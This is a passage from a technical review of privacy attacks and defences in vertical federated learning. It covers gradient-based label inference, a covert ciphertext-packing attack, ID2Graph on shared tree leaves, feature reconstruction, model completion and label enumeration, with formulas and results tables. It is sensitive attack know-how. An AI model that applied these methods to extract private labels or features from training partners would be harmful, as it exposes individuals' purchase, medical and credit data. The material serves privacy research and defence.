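The theorem doesn't explain these results, because Liu and colleagues used ResNet-20 for this comparison. The last layer of this small image network normally has 64 inputs, so even the smallest batch was twice the size the theorem could cover. The attack probably gets these results because it matches the gradients of all the platform's weights, while the theorem uses only the last layer. The gradient of every earlier weight is also a sum of the same unknown residuals multiplied by numbers the platform can compute, so each weight gives another equation. A standard ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, and a batch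 of 2,048 examples with ten classes has 20,480 unknown residual entries. Many of the equations may be nearly redundant, so the count doesn't guarantee a solution, but it suggests that a platform with few features can still get many equations if its bottom model is a large network.

The attack did better with a hundred classes than with ten. Across several datasets, accuracy first rose with the number of classes, then fell when there were very many, as with all 81 classes of NUS-WIDE. Liu and colleagues suggest that more varied labels leave fewer combinations that can be confused with one another, but that with too many classes the search becomes too hard. The number of gradient entries also grows with the number of classes, while the number of labels to find stays the same.

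These percentages don't carry over directly to the advertising example. If only 1% of users buy, an attacker who labels everyone a non-buyer is right 99% of the time without finding any buyers. Accuracy is a fair measure for the CIFAR datasets because their classes are equally common, but an attack on purchases would need a measure such as leak AUC. The two-class logistic regression results in the previous table are a better guide to that case, and they are much weaker.

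The platform can try to infer each user's label once per epoch, normally with different people in the batch. If an attack is right 89.3% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over three epochs is right about 97% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because the same unusual users are likely to cause errors each time, so the errors are probably not independent.

### The sign rule when a straight line replaces the sigmoid

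Some encrypted protocols replace the sigmoid with a straight line. This complicates the attack because the approximate residual, unlike the true one, may have the wrong sign. Hu and colleagues analysed this case in 2022. According to the summary by Yu and colleagues, Hu's label attack requires a batch no larger than the number of the platform's features and small initial model weights.

Hu and colleagues write the labels as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. Call the new label $s$, so that $s = 2y-1$. With the straight line $\sigma(\ell)\approx\tfrac12+\tfrac14\ell$, the residual becomes

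$$p - y \;\approx\; \frac{\ell}{4} - \frac{s}{2}$$

This has the opposite sign to the label as long as the logit $\ell$ is between −2 and 2. Outside that range the rule can fail. A buyer with a logit of 3 has an approximate residual of 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, so the platform would mistake that user for a non-buyer. The exact sigmoid would give a residual of about −0.05, which has the right sign.

If the weights start near zero, all the logits do too, and the rule works for every user. It becomes less reliable later because training moves the logits towards the edge of the safe range. The approximate residual is zero when $\ell = 2s$, so a user whom the model fits well ends up with a logit near 2 or −2 and a small residual of either sign.

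Hu and colleagues derived how many steps the rule stays valid. A simple version of such a calculation starts with all weights at zero, a learning rate of $\eta$, and features such that no user's full list, from both parties together, is longer than $R$. While every logit is between −2 and 2, every residual is smaller than 1 in size. One step then changes the weights by less than $\eta R$ in length, and any user's logit by less than $\eta R^2$. The rule therefore holds for at least the first

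$$\frac{2}{\eta R^2}$$

steps. With a learning rate of 0.01 and $R = 1$, that is 200 steps. In batches of 100, the platform would meet 20,000 different users in that time and could read every label, provided that it had at least 100 independent features. With $R^2 = 20$, which is modest for twenty standardised features, the guarantee covers only ten steps. This is a worst case, however, and the rule may go on working for most users long after it has run out.

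In protocols that use the exact sigmoid, such as that of Yang and colleagues, a platform with enough features can determine the signs at any step.

### How an active attacker gets more equations

Hu and colleagues also found that the platform can depart from the protocol to get more equations than it would normally receive. According to Yu and colleagues' summary, the platform adds dummy features and compresses the extra encrypted numbers, so that the batch is no longer too large.

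The attack exploits the step in which the platform asks the advertiser to decrypt its gradient. The platform holds the encrypted residual of every user, so it can form

$$\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{B} c_i\,r_i\Big]$$

for any multipliers $c_i$. The protocol expects it to use its real features as the multipliers, but the encryption can't enforce that. A made-up column of multipliers gives another equation. The simplest choice is 1 for one user and 0 for everyone else, and the decrypted result is then that user's residual.

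If the platform sent a separate request for each made-up column, the advertiser would notice far more numbers than the platform has features. The platform can avoid this by packing several numbers into one. Suppose the true results are 12 and 34. The platform can multiply the encryption of 34 by 1,000 and add the encryption of 12, which gives an encryption of 34,012. When the decrypted number comes back, the platform splits it into 34 and 12.

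With a 2,048-bit key, a single ciphertext can hold a number of nearly 2,048 bits. An ordinary number takes up 64 bits, so roughly 31 results fit in each ciphertext. A platform with 50 features could then solve for the labels of about 1,550 users in one step instead of 50.

The random mask that protects the platform's features also hides this attack. The advertiser sees only the packed number plus a random one, and if the random number is large enough, the advertiser cannot tell from the total whether the platform has packed extra numbers. Training can continue normally, because the platform can keep its real gradient in one part of each packed number.

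Yang and colleagues recommend boundary checks mainly with honest-but-curious parties in mind. A check that compares the number of features with the batch size wouldn't detect the packing, so these checks are a weak safeguard against a dishonest platform.

### When averaging does protect the labels

Against a platform that follows the protocol, averages protect labels best when the batch is much larger than the number of equations. A rough calculation for logistic regression shows how much larger it has to be. Suppose the platform's features behave like independent random numbers, and let $\rho$ be the number of features divided by the batch size. At the first step, every residual is −0.5 or 0.5. The least-squares estimate for a user is then $\rho$ times the true residual, on average, plus an error from the other users with a standard deviation of about $\tfrac12\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$. If the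 errors follow a normal distribution,

$$\text{leak AUC} \;\approx\; \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{1-\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Features per 100 users in the batch | Expected leak AUC at the first step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.68 |
| 25 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 1.00 |

The protection increases gradually as the batch grows, with no sudden jump just above the theorem's limit. A batch twice the number of features still leaks most of the labels. A lender with 13 features that trains on batches of 1,024 would get a leak AUC of about 0.56 from one step. Real features usually overlap in what they measure, which makes the attack weaker than in the table.

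#### Rare features

Some users are much more exposed than average. Suppose one user in 10,000 has watched a particular obscure film, and the platform has a column that is 1 for those users and 0 for the rest. If only one user in the batch has watched it, the others contribute zero to the average gradient for that column. The average is then that user's residual divided by the batch size, and its sign gives the label without any linear algebra. When a batch of 1,024 includes a user who has watched the film, there is about a 90% chance that nobody else in the batch has.

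Such columns are common in advertising and text data. Citeseer, one of the datasets Yang and colleagues used to test their system, has 181,395 rows and 105,354 columns but only 512,267 nonzero values, or fewer than five per column on average. If a column has five nonzero values and a batch of 1,000 rows contains one of them, the other four are all outside the batch about 98% of the time. Doubling or tripling the batch size would hardly change this.

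#### Many steps

Large batches also protect less over a whole training run than at a single step. A new step gives the platform new equations, but it also brings new unknowns because the predictions have changed. The labels, however, stay the same. Since each residual is $p_i - y_i$, the equation for feature $j$ can be written as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{B} x_{ij}\,y_i = \sum_{i=1}^{B} x_{ij}\,p_i - B\,g_j$$

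If the platform could estimate the predictions well, every step would add equations about the same labels. With 13 features, 100,000 users and batches of 1,024, it would have as many equations as users after about 79 epochs. The platform knows the predictions exactly at the first step if all weights start at zero. Later it knows only its own part of each logit, and errors in its estimates could easily hide the labels. Long training with large batches is therefore a risk that a single-step calculation doesn't capture, but its severity depends on how much the advertiser's features contribute to the predictions.

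Even where the platform can't identify individual buyers, it may learn how many there are. If its model includes a constant term, the gradient of that term is the average residual of the batch, which at the first step equals 0.5 minus the share of buyers. An average of 0.47 in a batch of 1,000 therefore means that 30 users bought, and a larger batch doesn't hide this total. In horizontal federated learning, Wainakh and colleagues used the related fact that the size of a batch gradient depends on how often each label occurs.

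#### Hiding who is in the batch

The platform can set up its equations only if it knows which users' features to put in them, so Tan and colleagues propose hiding this. The advertiser marks each user in a large set as included in training or not, flips each mark at random with a fixed probability, and sends the altered marks to the platform. Later it sends an encrypted value for each user the altered marks list as included, but many of these values are zeros instead of real residuals. The platform can't tell which are which, so it has to treat every listed user's residual as an unknown. Tan and colleagues require more listed users than the platform has features, which rules out solving the equations directly.

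This requirement is essential because, if the list were shorter, the platform could solve for the residual of everyone on it and see which were zero. The same applies to the protocol of Hardy and colleagues, where rows without a true match also contribute zeros. A platform with more independent features than rows in the batch would learn both the labels and which of its users the advertiser knows.

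Tan and colleagues argue that an attacker could then succeed only by trying every possible batch size and combination of users, which would take far too long, but this is too optimistic if the real batch is small. Suppose the platform has 500 features and a list of 760 users, of whom 100 have real residuals. Infinitely many sets of residuals fit the gradient, but most have hundreds of nonzero values. Any two sets with at most 100 nonzero values each differ for at most 200 users. If the features of every 200 users are linearly independent, which is likely with 500 varied features, two such sets can't both fit the gradient. The true set is therefore the only one that fits with so few nonzero values, and compressed sensing, a standard way to find sparse solutions, can often find it without trying every combination.

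Hidden membership is therefore more reliable when the batch also has a large number of real users compared with the number of features. If 400 of the 760 users are real, the argument above no longer yields a single solution, and the platform has too few equations to tell the real residuals from the zeros.

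## Do tree models and the training features leak too?

Every attack described so far uses a gradient that the receiving party can read. A platform that builds decision trees with an advertiser never needs to read one, because trees have no weights to adjust by gradient descent. Labels can still leak, since the advertiser uses them to choose the branches and the platform needs to know which users to sort at each branch. Features are at risk too, because the values that the parties exchange depend on both parties' data.

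### How two parties build boosted trees

A decision tree sorts users with yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone watched more than ten videos about running. Each question splits a group of users, called a node, into two smaller nodes. Nodes that aren't split further are called leaves, and the model adds the same number to the logit of everyone in a leaf. In gradient boosting, the parties build trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

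To compare possible questions, the label party computes two derivatives of each user's loss with respect to the logit. The first derivative is the residual, $g_i = p_i - y_i$, and the second is $h_i = p_i(1-p_i)$. Let $G$ and $H$ be the sums of these over a group of users, and give each group the value

$$V = \frac{G^2}{H+\lambda}$$

A question that splits a node into a left and a right part then has the score

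$$\tfrac12\,(V_{\text{left}}+V_{\text{right}}-V_{\text{node}})-\gamma$$

where the constants $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ discourage small or unhelpful splits. The score is high when most buyers fall on one side. The number for a leaf is $-G/(H+\lambda)$.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *SecureBoost*, showed how to find the best split when the parties hold different features. Their protocol is part of FATE and works as follows:

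1. The advertiser encrypts $g_i$ and $h_i$ for each user with the Paillier scheme. It sends them to the platform with a list of the users in the current node.
2. The platform sorts these users into bins for each of its features, such as 0–5 videos, 6–10 videos and so on. It adds up the encrypted derivatives in each bin and returns the totals.
3. The advertiser decrypts the totals, scores every possible split, including those on its own features, and picks the best.
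4. If the best split uses one of the platform's features, the advertiser tells the platform which feature and bin it chose. The platform stores the threshold privately and sends back the list of users who go left.
5. The parties repeat these steps for the two new nodes.

Suppose a node has six users and the model starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. The platform's low bin holds three non-buyers, and its high bin holds two buyers and one non-buyer. The advertiser decrypts totals of $G = 1.5$ for the low bin and $G = -0.5$ for the high bin, with $H = 0.75$ for each. If both constants are zero, the split scores about 1.33, and the leaf values are −2 and about 0.67.

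The platform reads neither the derivatives nor their totals. The design is still in use. *Vertical Federated Learning for Failure-Cause Identification in Disaggregated Microwave Networks* (2025) applies a similar system, FedTree, in which the label party also decrypts sums of derivatives.

### What the platform can still see

The lists of users are not encrypted. In the example, the platform knows that the advertiser chose its split as the best one for six particular people, dividing them into two groups of three. Cheng and colleagues point out that users in the same leaf probably belong to the same class, yet they state in their abstract that the method "reveals no information of each private data provider".

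The numbers attached to leaves would reveal even more. If the model starts by giving everyone a probability of $a$, and $\lambda$ is negligible, the share of buyers in a leaf of the first tree with the number $w$ is

$$\theta = a + a(1-a)\,w$$

For the leaf with the number 0.67, this gives 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.67, or two buyers out of three. The label party should therefore keep these numbers to itself.

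Cheng and colleagues also suggest that the label party build the first tree alone, using only its own features, because that tree separates the classes most clearly. Their evidence is leaf purity, the share of a leaf's users who belong to its larger class. On two credit datasets, average purity fell from 0.81 and 0.72 in the first tree to 0.67 and 0.64 in the second, which they consider safe. These figures are hard to reconcile with their other results. Average purity can't be lower than the larger class's share of all users. On the first dataset, a single tree that predicted almost no positives was 93% accurate, so that share must be about 0.93, which is higher than both purities reported for that dataset.

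Lists of users usually reveal less about an individual than a residual does. The sign of a residual gives the true label even when the model's prediction is wrong. With lists, the platform learns roughly what the model can predict, because a non-buyer with the same features as a buyer lands in the same leaf, and changing one user's label would rarely change the split. The difference shrinks if the trees are deep enough to memorise individual users.

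### Turning shared leaves into label groups

Takahashi, Liu and Liu found that a dozen earlier protocols show these lists to every party (*Eliminating Label Leakage in Tree-Based Vertical Federated Learning*, 2023). An honest-but-curious feature party can run their attack, ID2Graph, if it knows the number of classes, even without labelled examples.

1. The attacker draws a graph with a point for each user and links any two users who share a leaf. With boosted trees, sharing a leaf in tree $t$ adds $0.6^{t-1}$ to the strength of the link, because later trees carry less information about the labels. Two users who share a leaf in the first and third trees have a link of strength 1.36.
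2. It runs the Louvain method, a standard algorithm that divides a graph into communities with strong links inside them and weak links between them.
3. It adds each user's community to its own features and uses k-means to sort the users into as many groups as there are classes.

The attacker doesn't see every leaf, only those that its own features produced.

The experiments covered random forests, whose trees are independent of one another, and XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting. Each model had five trees with a maximum depth of six, and the attacker held half the features. The table gives the V-measure, which is 0 if the groups contain no information about the classes and 1 if the groups match the classes exactly. The third column gives the V-measure when the attacker clusters its own features without the trees.

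| Dataset | Classes | Own features only | ID2Graph, random forest | ID2Graph, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breastcancer | 2 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Parkinson | 2 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Phishing | 2 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Pucrio | 5 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Obesity | 7 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Fars | 8 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Drive | 11 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
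| Avila | 12 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The trees helped the attacker on every dataset, but by very different amounts. On Breastcancer and Fashion-MNIST, the attacker could have achieved much of the score using only its own features. On Phishing, the XGBoost result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.18. Deeper trees generally leaked more until the leaves became too small to link many users. As with other clustering attacks, the attacker still has to work out which label each group has.

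The main remedy that Takahashi and colleagues propose is to hide the most revealing nodes. Let $q_c$ be the share of class $c$ in a node and $Q_c$ its share among all users. The label party computes

$$\sum_c q_c\log\frac{q_c}{Q_c}$$

for the users in the node, and again for those outside it. If either result exceeds a limit, the label party doesn't show the node to the others and continues that branch using only its own features. If 10% of all users buy but half of those in a node do, the sum for the node is about 0.51. The proof limits how much one node reveals about the labels, but ID2Graph combines many nodes, so the limit doesn't apply to the attack as a whole. In the experiments, this remedy still gave a better balance between privacy and accuracy than the alternatives in most settings.

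A newer protocol, *Guard-GBDT* (2025), keeps both the node lists and the derivatives split into secret shares while the parties build the trees, which hides the lists that ID2Graph needs.

### When can the label party recover features?

The label party reads the embeddings in an unencrypted protocol, so recovering features might seem easier than recovering labels. Ye, Jiang and colleagues, in *Feature Reconstruction Attacks and Countermeasures of DNN Training in Vertical Federated Learning*, prove that it can be impossible. In their set-up, the feature party has a single layer with weights $W$ and sends $z = Wx$. For any rotation $U$,

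$$(WU^{\top})(Ux) = Wx$$

so the rotated features $Ux$ with the weights $WU^{\top}$ would produce the same embedding. Training doesn't break the tie, because each gradient step changes both sets of weights in a matching way. Infinitely many sets of features therefore fit everything the label party sees, even if it sends false gradients.

The proof assumes that the label party knows nothing about the features. If it knows that one of them is binary, such as whether a patient has a symptom, it can rule out most rotations because they would turn the zeros and ones into other numbers. Ye and colleagues built a search that recovered every binary feature on six datasets, even though the label party followed the protocol and had no example records. The finding matters for medical data, where many features are binary. It applies less directly when the feature party has a deeper bottom model.

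#### Collusion with the coordinator

In 2020, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Privacy Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning*, attacked two encrypted protocols in FATE. Their reverse multiplication attack targets logistic regression with a coordinator. The platform's part of each logit travels encrypted, but if the coordinator shares its private key, the advertiser can read it. The coordinator also knows the platform's gradients, which show how the platform's weights $\theta$ change. For a user with features $x$, two successive epochs give the equation

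$$(\theta_t - \theta_{t-1})\cdot x = \ell_t - \ell_{t-1}$$

where $\ell$ is the platform's part of the logit. Suppose the platform has two features. In one epoch, its weights change by (0.2, 0.1) and its part of the logit by 0.8. In the next, the changes are (0.1, 0.3) and 0.9. The only features that fit both equations are 3 and 2.

The advertiser needs as many independent equations as the platform has features. Training for 100 epochs with batches of fewer than 500 records produced enough equations on Credit (30,000 customers, with 10 features at the platform) and Vehicle (946 records, with 9), so the advertiser could recover all of the platform's data. The attack failed on Breast, which has 699 records and 20 features at the platform.

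Weng and colleagues call this attacker semi-honest, but Hardy and colleagues use a definition that rules out collusion. Collusion would harm the advertiser just as much, because the platform could decrypt the residuals with the coordinator's key and read every label.

#### Marks hidden in the gradients

In the reverse sum attack on SecureBoost, the advertiser acts alone. A gradient takes up 64 bits, but the encryption works on numbers of 1,024 bits, so the software normally fills the other 960 with zeros. The advertiser fills them with marks instead. Suppose it marks users A, B and C with 1, 10 and 100. If the marks in a bin's total add up to 101, the platform must have put A and C in that bin. The marks are too small to affect training noticeably, and the platform can't see them because it has only the encrypted values.

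On the Credit dataset, Weng and colleagues used the smallest marks to place 1,860 customers, about 8% of those in the training data, in the correct bins for all ten features while training a single tree. A scheme that covered about 11,500 customers placed only 5–19% of them correctly, depending on the feature.

The advertiser learns only the order of the bins, not the values in them. With 320 complete customer records, it could also find the boundaries of every bin. Weng and colleagues trained a new model on the stolen information. It was 81.23% accurate, the same as the original, and they take this as evidence that the information is commercially valuable. But they describe 25,000 of the 30,000 customers as harmless, so labelling everyone harmless would be about 83% accurate.

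They call this attacker semi-honest too, but it falsifies part of its messages, so it is an active attacker in Yu and colleagues' sense. Weng and colleagues warn that secret-sharing the node lists might not stop it.

### Reconstructing labels and features from model changes

*Vulnerabilities of Data Protection in Vertical Federated Learning Training and Countermeasures* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents VFLRecon, an attack that recovers either labels or features. It uses the change in the attacker's bottom model over one training step, called the posterior difference. The gradient behind that change depends on the label and on the other party's embedding, so the change carries information about both.

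The attacker follows the protocol but must know the structure of the whole network. It also needs a small set of complete records that resemble the training data and include both parties' features and the labels. The paper mentions both 100 and 1,000 records. The attack has three steps.

1. The attacker plays all the parties and trains its own copy of the joint model on the complete records. At each step, it records the gradient of its bottom model's output, that output before and after the update, the weights before and after, and its own features.
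2. It trains a second network to predict the label, or the other party's features, from these records.
3. During the real training, it records the same values for its actual bottom model and feeds them to the second network.

Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on three tabular and three image datasets. The attacker usually held half the features. The baseline was a model trained on the complete records to predict the missing values from the attacker's features alone. Feature error is the mean squared error, so lower values mean a better reconstruction.

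| Dataset | Label accuracy, baseline | Label accuracy, unencrypted | Label accuracy, encrypted | Feature error, baseline | Feature error, unencrypted | Feature error, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorless Drive Diagnosis | 62% | 87% | 86% | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Criteo | 55% | 91% | 92% | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Avazu | 63% | 89% | 88% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 62% | 87% | 85% | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
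| BHI | 72% | 86% | 88% | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| CelebA | 65% | 90% | 88% | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The main results, 92% label accuracy and a feature error of 0.05, come from the Criteo dataset with encryption on. Encryption changed the average label accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

This is unsurprising because the attacker, the feature party, can still read the gradients of its own bottom model. Zhu and colleagues encrypted the embedding it sends, so the label party multiplies that embedding by the top model's first weights without reading it. The result confirms that encrypting the embeddings doesn't protect the labels, but it doesn't cover protocols that release only batch averages or keep gradients in secret shares.

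The feature results are harder to judge because the image baselines are weak. Their errors are 0.22 to 0.25, and if pixel values run from 0 to 1, guessing mid-grey everywhere gives an error of at most 0.25. The attack's errors of 0.01 to 0.05 are still far lower. The attack's success also depends on how many features the attacker already has. On Sensorless Drive Diagnosis, label accuracy was 91% with three quarters of the features and 81% with one quarter, and it fell sharply with fewer than a quarter. Changing the batch size between 1 and 128 made little difference.

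For recovering labels, VFLRecon is most useful when the top model is trainable and there are many classes. On Sensorless Drive Diagnosis, which has eleven classes, it was 92% accurate with a trainable top model, compared with 56% for the 2022 attack by Fu, Zhang and colleagues, which reads labels directly from returned gradients. With two classes, it beat Li and colleagues' gradient-length attack by three to seven percentage points. But Zhu and colleagues did not compare VFLRecon with the direction attack, which is usually stronger than the gradient-length attack.

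### Which attacks need more than curiosity?

| Attack | Attacker | What it recovers | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID2Graph | Feature party | Groups of users with similar labels | The number of classes |
| Search for binary features | Label party | Features that are 0 or 1 | Knowledge that the features are binary, and a feature party with one layer |
| VFLRecon | Either party | Labels or features | Complete example records and the network's structure |
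| Reverse multiplication | Label party | All features | Collusion with the coordinator |
| Reverse sum | Label party | Bins of marked users | False digits in the gradients |

The first three work for an honest-but-curious party, although VFLRecon also needs auxiliary data. Recent studies of feature reconstruction mostly assume a similar attacker. *CausShield* (2026) assumes a label party that follows the protocol, knows the structure of the feature party's model and may have complete records from a similar population. *Guarding the Middle* (2026) assumes a server that knows the structure of the client's layers and has similar data. The server trains a network to reconstruct inputs from embeddings.

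Active attacks used to be clearly stronger. In feature-space hijacking, a malicious server sends gradients that train the client's layers to produce embeddings the server can decode. Fu, Ma and colleagues explained in *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose* (2023) that the server needs public data of the same kind as the client's. They also found a way to detect the attack. In normal training, gradients for examples with the same label resemble one another more than gradients for examples with different labels do. This similarity leaks labels, but it disappears in hijacked training, so a client that knows its own labels can use it to check whether the server is honest.

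That check does not help against a server that follows the protocol. According to *LightSplit* (2026), a passive attack called SDAR reconstructs inputs as well as hijacking does, but it needs auxiliary data. An older passive attack, UnSplit, needs only the structure of the client's layers. Active attackers may also be getting harder to catch, since *URVFL* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes its attack on vertical learning as undetectable.

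With language models, the features and labels are nearly the same text, so a server that recovers the inputs also recovers nearly all the labels. *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack that searches for input tokens whose embeddings match those the client sent.

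## Would the labels be safe if no gradient could be read?

Suppose the platform and the advertiser keep every gradient and weight in secret shares until training ends. The platform then receives its finished bottom model, which it needs to compute embeddings for new users. It has never read a gradient, not even a batch average, but its model still depends on the labels because the gradients that trained it were computed using them.

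In the earlier example with a linear top model, buyer A's gradient was (−1.8, −0.9) and non-buyer B's was (0.2, 0.1). Training moves embeddings against their gradients, so A's embedding tends to move in the direction (2, 1) and B's in the opposite direction. After many steps, most buyers lie on one side and most non-buyers on the other. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Protecting Split Learning by Potential Energy Loss*, explain why this is hard to avoid. The advertiser computes its prediction from the embedding, so the embedding has to contain all the information in the prediction. (This assumes that only the platform supplies features.)

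### Completing the model with a few labels

Fu and colleagues showed in 2022 how a feature party can build the missing half of the network. In their passive attack, called model completion, the platform waits until training ends, adds layers with random weights to its bottom model, and tunes the result on a few dozen users whose labels it knows. It also trains on its unlabelled users with a method called MixMatch, which uses the model's predictions as their labels. The completed model can predict a label for anyone whose features the platform has, including people who were not in the training data.

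In the main experiments, the attacker held half of each image, half of the ad features or one of two paragraphs of text. The table shows accuracy in percent for every dataset except BHI, for which it shows the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For CIFAR-100, a guess counts as right if the true class is among the top five.

| Dataset | Known labels | Joint model, new examples | Passive attack, training examples | Passive attack, new examples | Active attack, training examples |
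|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 63.0 | 84.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 400 | 75.1 | 62.7 | 43.2 | 67.3 |
| CINIC-10 | 40 | 73.7 | 72.1 | 54.4 | 78.2 |
| Yahoo Answers | 100 | 71.7 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 64.2 |
| Criteo | 100 | 71.3 | 68.3 | 67.9 | 68.8 |
| BHI | 70 | 83.4 | 76.1 | 75.2 | 78.2 |

Most of the attack's accuracy comes from the trained bottom model. When Fu and colleagues replaced it with a random one and trained on the same 40 CIFAR-10 labels, accuracy on training examples was 17.0% instead of 80.2%. With ten labels, one per class, it was 11.6% instead of 65.5%. Zheng and colleagues call this kind of gain the bottom model advantage, defined as the attacker's error without the bottom model minus its error with it. They count protection as perfect when the difference is zero.

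In the active attack, the platform also enlarges the updates to its own weights during training. For each weight, it keeps a running average $v$ of the gradient and multiplies the update by roughly

$$r = 1 + \frac{v_{\text{now}}}{v_{\text{before}}}$$

within fixed limits. If the average stays the same, the factor is 2. If it reverses, which suggests that the weight has overshot, the factor drops to the lower limit. The platform's embeddings then improve faster than the other party's, and the top model comes to rely on them more. This raised accuracy on training examples by between 0.5 and 6.1 points. The joint model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only 1.4 points, and on BHI its score rose, so the advertiser would probably not notice.

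The attack is weaker with more parties. On BHI, the active attacker's F1 score stayed above 0.70 with up to eight parties and fell to 0.64 with ten. It rose to 0.76 when the attacker added two features that overlapped with those of other parties.

### Is an accurate guess a leak?

A platform can guess some labels without receiving any message, because what people view is related to what they buy. Raw accuracy can therefore be a misleading measure of label leakage, as Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) show in *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* They trained models on MNIST under a strict privacy rule that limits how much any one label can affect the result. One model still predicted 96.2% of the training labels correctly, because the digit is visible in the picture. On a log of ad clicks, always guessing "no click" would be about 97% accurate.

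They therefore measure an attacker's advantage:

$$\text{advantage} = \text{accuracy of the attack} - \text{best accuracy from the features alone}$$

*Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks* (Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues, 2024) makes the same comparison between an informed and an uninformed attacker. It adds a ratio-based measure because an average difference can miss rare but serious cases. For example, if a message completely exposes one user in 10,000 and nobody else, the attacker's average accuracy rises by at most 0.01 percentage points.

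The results for model completion give a rough upper limit on its advantage. Nobody knows the best possible accuracy from half the features, but it is at least what the completed model achieves on new examples. So the attack's advantage is at most the drop in accuracy from training examples to new ones, apart from sampling error. That drop is about 17 points on CIFAR-10, 1 point on BHI and 0.4 points on Criteo, and there is none on Yahoo Answers.

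On the image datasets with ten or more classes, the bottom model has probably memorised some individual labels. On CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, the active attacker had only half of each image, but it predicted the labels of training examples better than the joint model predicted those of whole new images. On Criteo, the attacker learned almost nothing about individual users beyond what their features predict. Hiding gradients would make a large difference to label privacy there, because the Criteo gradients discussed earlier separated the two classes almost perfectly.

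### Attacks that need no labelled examples

*Label Leakage and Protection from Forward Embedding in Vertical Federated Learning* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that works on one batch of embeddings at a time and otherwise needs only the rough share of positive labels.

1. The platform subtracts the batch's average embedding from each embedding.
2. It finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, using a singular value decomposition.
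3. It scores each user by the distance from the average along that direction.
4. It splits the users into two groups by score and labels the smaller group as buyers.

Suppose three non-buyers are at 0 along this direction and one buyer is at 4. The average is 1, so the non-buyers score 1 and the buyer scores 3. This *spectral attack* has a guarantee when the squared distance between the two class averages is at least $6\sigma^2/\epsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ measures the spread within each class and $\epsilon$ is the share of the smaller class. If a quarter of the users buy, the guarantee requires the averages to be nearly five standard deviations apart.

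Ad data seem to fall well short of that. On Criteo, with five layers at the platform and three at the advertiser, the leak AUC was about 0.78. It was still about 0.75 when the advertiser added Marvell's noise to the gradients or randomly flipped some labels before training. Sun and colleagues conclude that these defences don't protect the labels from this attack.

However, the leak AUC in their results never exceeded the joint model's own AUC on new examples. On Avazu, another advertising dataset, the leak AUC was 0.726 and the model's was 0.753. On a version of Criteo with equal classes, they were 0.782 and 0.783. This suggests that the attack recovers roughly what the joint model predicts, so it will usually miss a buyer to whom the model assigns a low probability of buying. By Wu and colleagues' definition, a leak AUC of 0.75 after label flipping does not necessarily mean that individual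 labels leaked.

#### Trying every assignment of labels

The Label Enumeration Attack, which Jiang and colleagues published in 2026, starts from the platform's features instead of its embeddings. The attacker has no labelled examples but must know the number of classes.

1. The platform clusters its users by their features into as many groups as there are classes.
2. It lists every way of assigning the labels to the groups. Three classes give six assignments.
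3. For each assignment, it copies its untrained bottom model, adds a top model of its own if the real system has one, and computes the gradient that those labels would produce in the first round.
4. It compares each result with the gradient from the first round of the real training and keeps the assignment with the highest cosine.
5. It trains that copy to the end on the labels it has assigned.

On a breast cancer dataset, with a neural network and a trainable top model, the cosine was 0.87 for the right assignment and −0.70 for the wrong one. Ten classes would require 3,628,800 copies, so a faster version handles two groups at a time and needs 190. The faster version took about 82 minutes on MNIST.

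| Dataset | Classes | Clustering accuracy (%) | Attack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 2 | 92.1–93.2 | 91.5–96.5 |
| Give-me-some-credit | 2 | 93.5 | 81.2–94.0 |
| MNIST, three digits | 3 | 93.0 | 96.3–98.3 |
| MNIST, five digits | 5 | 91.2 | 88.9–96.3 |
| MNIST, all digits | 10 | 88.7 | 82.8–94.0 |

The credit result is weaker than it looks. Jiang and colleagues say that one label is about ten times as common as the other in that dataset, so always guessing the common label would be right about 91% of the time.

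For all 60,000 MNIST training labels, the attack needs less than 22 bits of information from the advertiser, enough to choose one of 3,628,800 assignments. The rest comes from the platform's own features, and the attack fails when these don't separate the classes. With only one credit feature, clustering was 48.7% accurate and the attack was 50.8% accurate. Jiang and colleagues also measured accuracy on validation examples, which can't show whether the labels of training examples leaked.

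The method also needs the platform's own gradient from the first round. A batch average is enough, so it can work under homomorphic encryption, but not if the gradients stay in secret shares. If the top model is trainable, the attacker also relies on its initial weights all being positive. This is a serious restriction because ordinary random initialisation produces both signs.

### Do the attacks fail when the task changes?

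In *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that attacks on embeddings succeed mainly because the labels match groups that already exist in the features. For example, pictures of digits fall into ten groups by shape, and the usual labels are the names of those groups.

To test this, they kept the images and merged the classes into new ones. One MNIST task was to tell odd digits from even ones. A CIFAR-10 task had five classes, each combining two original ones, such as cats and dogs or ships and aeroplanes. They trained a joint model for each task, keeping its accuracy within about two points of the original, and then ran model completion and an attack that clusters embeddings.

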